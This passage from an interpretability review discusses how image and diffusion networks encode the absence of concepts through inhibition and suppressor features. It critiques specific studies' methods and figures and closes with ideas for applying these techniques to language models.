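The next experiment used three networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For each channel in a network's last main layer, which responds to the same pattern anywhere in an image, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the channel's average activation. For the third network, a vision transformer, they used neurons instead of channels and took each neuron's minimum activation over the image.

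| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most channels encode the absence of concepts.

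These figures probably overstate how much the absences matter. The researchers selected the patches with the lowest values for each channel, so some drop was likely. In the first two networks, they also averaged over the whole image before applying the ReLU, so a very negative value in one corner lowers the average even if nothing changes elsewhere. With larger patches, the VGG19 average fell to −0.38, but an average taken after the ReLU cannot be negative.

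The effect on predictions is better evidence. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches along the image's border. This changed the prediction for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch can also add evidence for another class, as one showing a German shepherd does for "German shepherd". When they prevented any neuron from rising above its original activation, so that the patches could only suppress, the figures fell to 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Inhibition therefore changes some predictions, but most of the 84% seems to depend on increases in activation. They regard the test as a conservative estimate because it used only one channel per image.

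They also compared their method with one by Mu and Andreas (2020), which describes neurons with logical expressions such as "water and not blue". There, "not" means that the neuron tends not to fire where the concept appears. In VGG19, activation was 2.53 with random patches pasted in and 2.51 with patches of the negated concepts, so these concepts mostly fail to drive the neurons and don't inhibit them. Undriven and suppressed features differ in the same way.

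Encoded absences seem most useful for telling similar classes apart. For example, a ResNet-50 channel that supports "Border Collie" had some of its lowest values on patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed. This pattern recurred across channels, but the evidence is qualitative. For each published example, the researchers hand-picked three of the eight lowest patches.

### Removing a bias that depends on absence

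Hesse and colleagues then showed that overlooking an encoded absence can leave a bias in place. In a public set of skin lesion photographs, colourful patches often appear next to benign lesions, so a network can learn to look for the patch instead of the disease. The researchers exaggerated this correlation by adding a patch to every benign training image and to no malignant ones.

A standard remedy penalises the network during training whenever the patch contributes to the "benign" output. The patch can still inhibit the "malignant" output, so the network can treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. The new version also penalises the patch's contribution to the "malignant" output on benign images (a non-target attribution). The table gives the share of lesions each network classified correctly.

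| Training | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on "benign" only | 96% | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both outputs | 91% | 74% | 88% | 43% |

The second penalty weakened the bias but did not eliminate it. With both penalties, a patch still cuts the network's accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%, whereas a network that ignored patches would do equally well with and without them. On images without patches, the network averaged 81%, the same as a network trained on unbiased data, and Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that they had removed the bias.

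### What a negative score can prove

Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative non-target attribution does not by itself prove that the model encodes an absence. Attribution scores are noisy, and reading a negative score as inhibition assumes that whatever replaced the concept in the image would be neutral.

They checked this by inserting the concept into images that lacked it. Adding a colourful patch to malignant lesions lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73 and raised the average negative attribution from 927 to 1,469. This supports the claim that the patch inhibits the output, but the images already had 63% as much negative attribution without the patch. On ImageNet, random images also had 63% as much negative attribution as images chosen for containing a channel's least activating patches. Total negative attribution is therefore weak evidence, and a researcher needs to insert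 the suspected concept and measure the change.

### Earlier work on inputs that cancel

Research on tabular data had already shown how attribution can miss inhibition. *CAFE* (Dejl, Ayoobi et al., 2023) uses a network that computes XNOR, which outputs 1 if two binary inputs match and 0 if they differ. One hidden unit computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), another computes ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and the output is 1 minus their sum. When both inputs are 1, they cancel in each hidden unit, and the output of 1 comes entirely from the bias. All the existing methods compared in the paper gave both inputs a score of zero, as if neither input affected the output.

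Their own method, CAFE, carries positive and negative effects through the network separately. At maximum sensitivity to conflicts, it gives each input scores of both +1 and −1, and gives the bias a score of 1.

*Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a later version of this work, defines when one input counteracts another. In its example, a unit estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9*x*₁ − *x*₂), where *x*₁ is chest pain and *x*₂ is pain that gets worse with breathing. When both are present, the output is 0. Removing *x*₂ raises it to 0.9, and removing *x*₁ as well returns it to 0. *x*₂ counteracts *x*₁ because it reverses an effect that *x*₁ would otherwise have.

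If the patient had no chest pain, removing *x*₂ would change nothing, so there would be no conflict under the definition. The definition therefore distinguishes a suppressed unit from one that has an active suppressor but nothing driving it. In the multilayer perceptrons that the researchers tested, gradient-based methods missed conflicts in an average of 49% of neurons.

In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) look for cancellation in image models and give reasons to distrust minimisation. A ReLU outputs zero however far below zero its input is, so negative weights that only push the input lower bring no benefit in training. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, the images that minimise a feature look like colour-reversed versions of those that maximise it. In later layers the relationship seems arbitrary. People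 in an experiment learned to predict the minimising images from the maximising ones for the first layer but not for later layers.

Hamblin and colleagues instead study *maximally tense images*, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. Without the negative weights, the feature would mistakenly fire on these images. The suppressed "can't answer" feature in the first worked example is also both excited and inhibited in this way. Some tense images for a curve-detecting feature in InceptionV1 contain one curve that excites the feature and, elsewhere in the image, another with the opposite orientation. Hesse and colleagues' method partly avoids the objection to minimisation because it pastes the least activating patches onto images that excite the channel.

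Tension can also come from superposition. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, which requires 12 hidden units to do exactly. Each output responded only to its own input when the network had 12 units, but unrelated inputs both excited and inhibited it when the network had fewer. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, many features also shared the same tense images. This suggests interference, because useful inhibition should be more specific to each feature.

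### A "dog" feature that inhibits cats

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply attribution graphs to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Their main model is FLUX.1 schnell, which processes the prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. They trained transcoders for both streams in the first 16 of its 57 blocks.

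An image generator has no next token to trace back from, so each graph explains one feature that the researcher chooses, at one position and one step. The graph breaks down that feature's pre-activation, so it works even if the feature is inactive. All the other features in the graph must be active, so it leaves out inactive features in the middle of a circuit.

In the graph for an image feature that represents cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that fires on the word "dog" and has many negative arrows. They suspected that it suppresses cat features when the prompt asks for a dog. They don't give the prompt for this graph, but it probably mentioned a dog, because the dog feature had to be active to appear and they report that it is inactive on cat prompts. If so, the cat feature may well have been inactive, and it was in the graph because the researchers had chosen to explain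 it. The finding came from an exploratory search in which they inspected about 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs.

To test the suppressor, the researchers wrote prompts for 12 scenes, each with a dog version and a cat version, and generated three images per prompt. They changed a feature by multiplying its activation by a negative number, which reverses its effect and makes it much stronger. Annotators labelled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

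| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features × −60 | Cat gone in 88.9% of images |
| Dog | Suppressor × −60 | Cat in 0% |
| Dog | Dog features × −60 | Dog gone in 80.6%, cat in 2.8% |
| Dog | Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | Cat in 36.1% |

Reversing the suppressor alone never produced a cat. Mazur and colleagues say the graph predicts this, because other features carry the information that the image should show a dog. They conclude from the combined intervention that their graphs capture "active suppression, distinct from absence of activation".

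The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. The negative arrows show that the "dog" feature lowers the cat feature's pre-activation, at least in the replacement model, but not that the cat feature would fire without it. The interventions don't show this either, because the researchers never set the suppressor to zero. As in the tests on Haiku, reversing a suppressor turns its inhibition into positive input, which could make the cat feature fire even if nothing else was activating it.

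The combined intervention also lacks a control. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike the test on dog features alone, it includes the suppressor and turns the dog features down by less. The weaker reduction might by itself leave enough of a generic animal for a cat to emerge. Applying −20 to the dog features alone would test this.

Two further checks could show whether the cat feature is suppressed or just lacks positive input. The researchers could read its positive inputs from a graph of a dog prompt, and they could set the suppressor to zero and measure whether the cat feature fires. The first check might be inconclusive because, in their graphs for image features, error nodes account for about 30% of the pre-activation that the method tries to explain, and the method leaves out constant terms.

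The same study includes a case in which inhibition seems to be missing. Given the prompt "a room without a cat", the model usually draws a cat. A text feature for emptiness fires on "without", but when this and related features were strengthened, the model left the cat out of only 12.5% of images, compared with 8.75% without intervention. Turning down the text features for cats removed the cat every time. The model appears to represent the negation in the text stream but not to connect it strongly to the cat features.

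### Applying these methods to language models

None of these studies tested a text-generating language model, although Hesse and colleagues suggest that non-target attribution could reveal concepts that inhibit a next-token prediction. Lindsey and colleagues came close when they worked out the inputs to "can't answer" on the question about Michael Jordan. To apply the image method to a language model, researchers would repeat this over a large and varied set of questions and collect the features with the strongest negative arrows into "can't answer". They would not need matched prompts, but they would still have to choose the feature to explain.

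Minimisation would also be easy to try. When researchers label a feature, they could read the texts on which its pre-activation is lowest. However, the value may be low because a suppressor is active while nothing drives the feature, or because an opposite concept shares its direction, as Bal found. Researchers could avoid the first problem by searching for tense prompts, where the feature has strong positive and negative inputs. They could add up the positive and negative inputs separately and rank prompts by whichever total is smaller in size. "Can't answer" would score 5 with inputs of +5 and −9, but 0 with inputs of 0 and −9. Interference could still produce high scores, so researchers would need to compare them with the scores of unrelated features.

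Inserting a concept is harder in text than in an image. A patch in the corner of a photograph leaves most of the picture unchanged, but an extra name in a question can change what the question means and where the model attends. Adding a vector to the model's activations inserts the concept without changing the words. Macar and colleagues did this in Gemma, and the gates they found fit Hesse and colleagues' definition because these gates are most active when no concept is injected. The same method could test other suspected absences, for example by injecting the concept of fiction while the model processes a harmful request and measuring which refusal features become less active.
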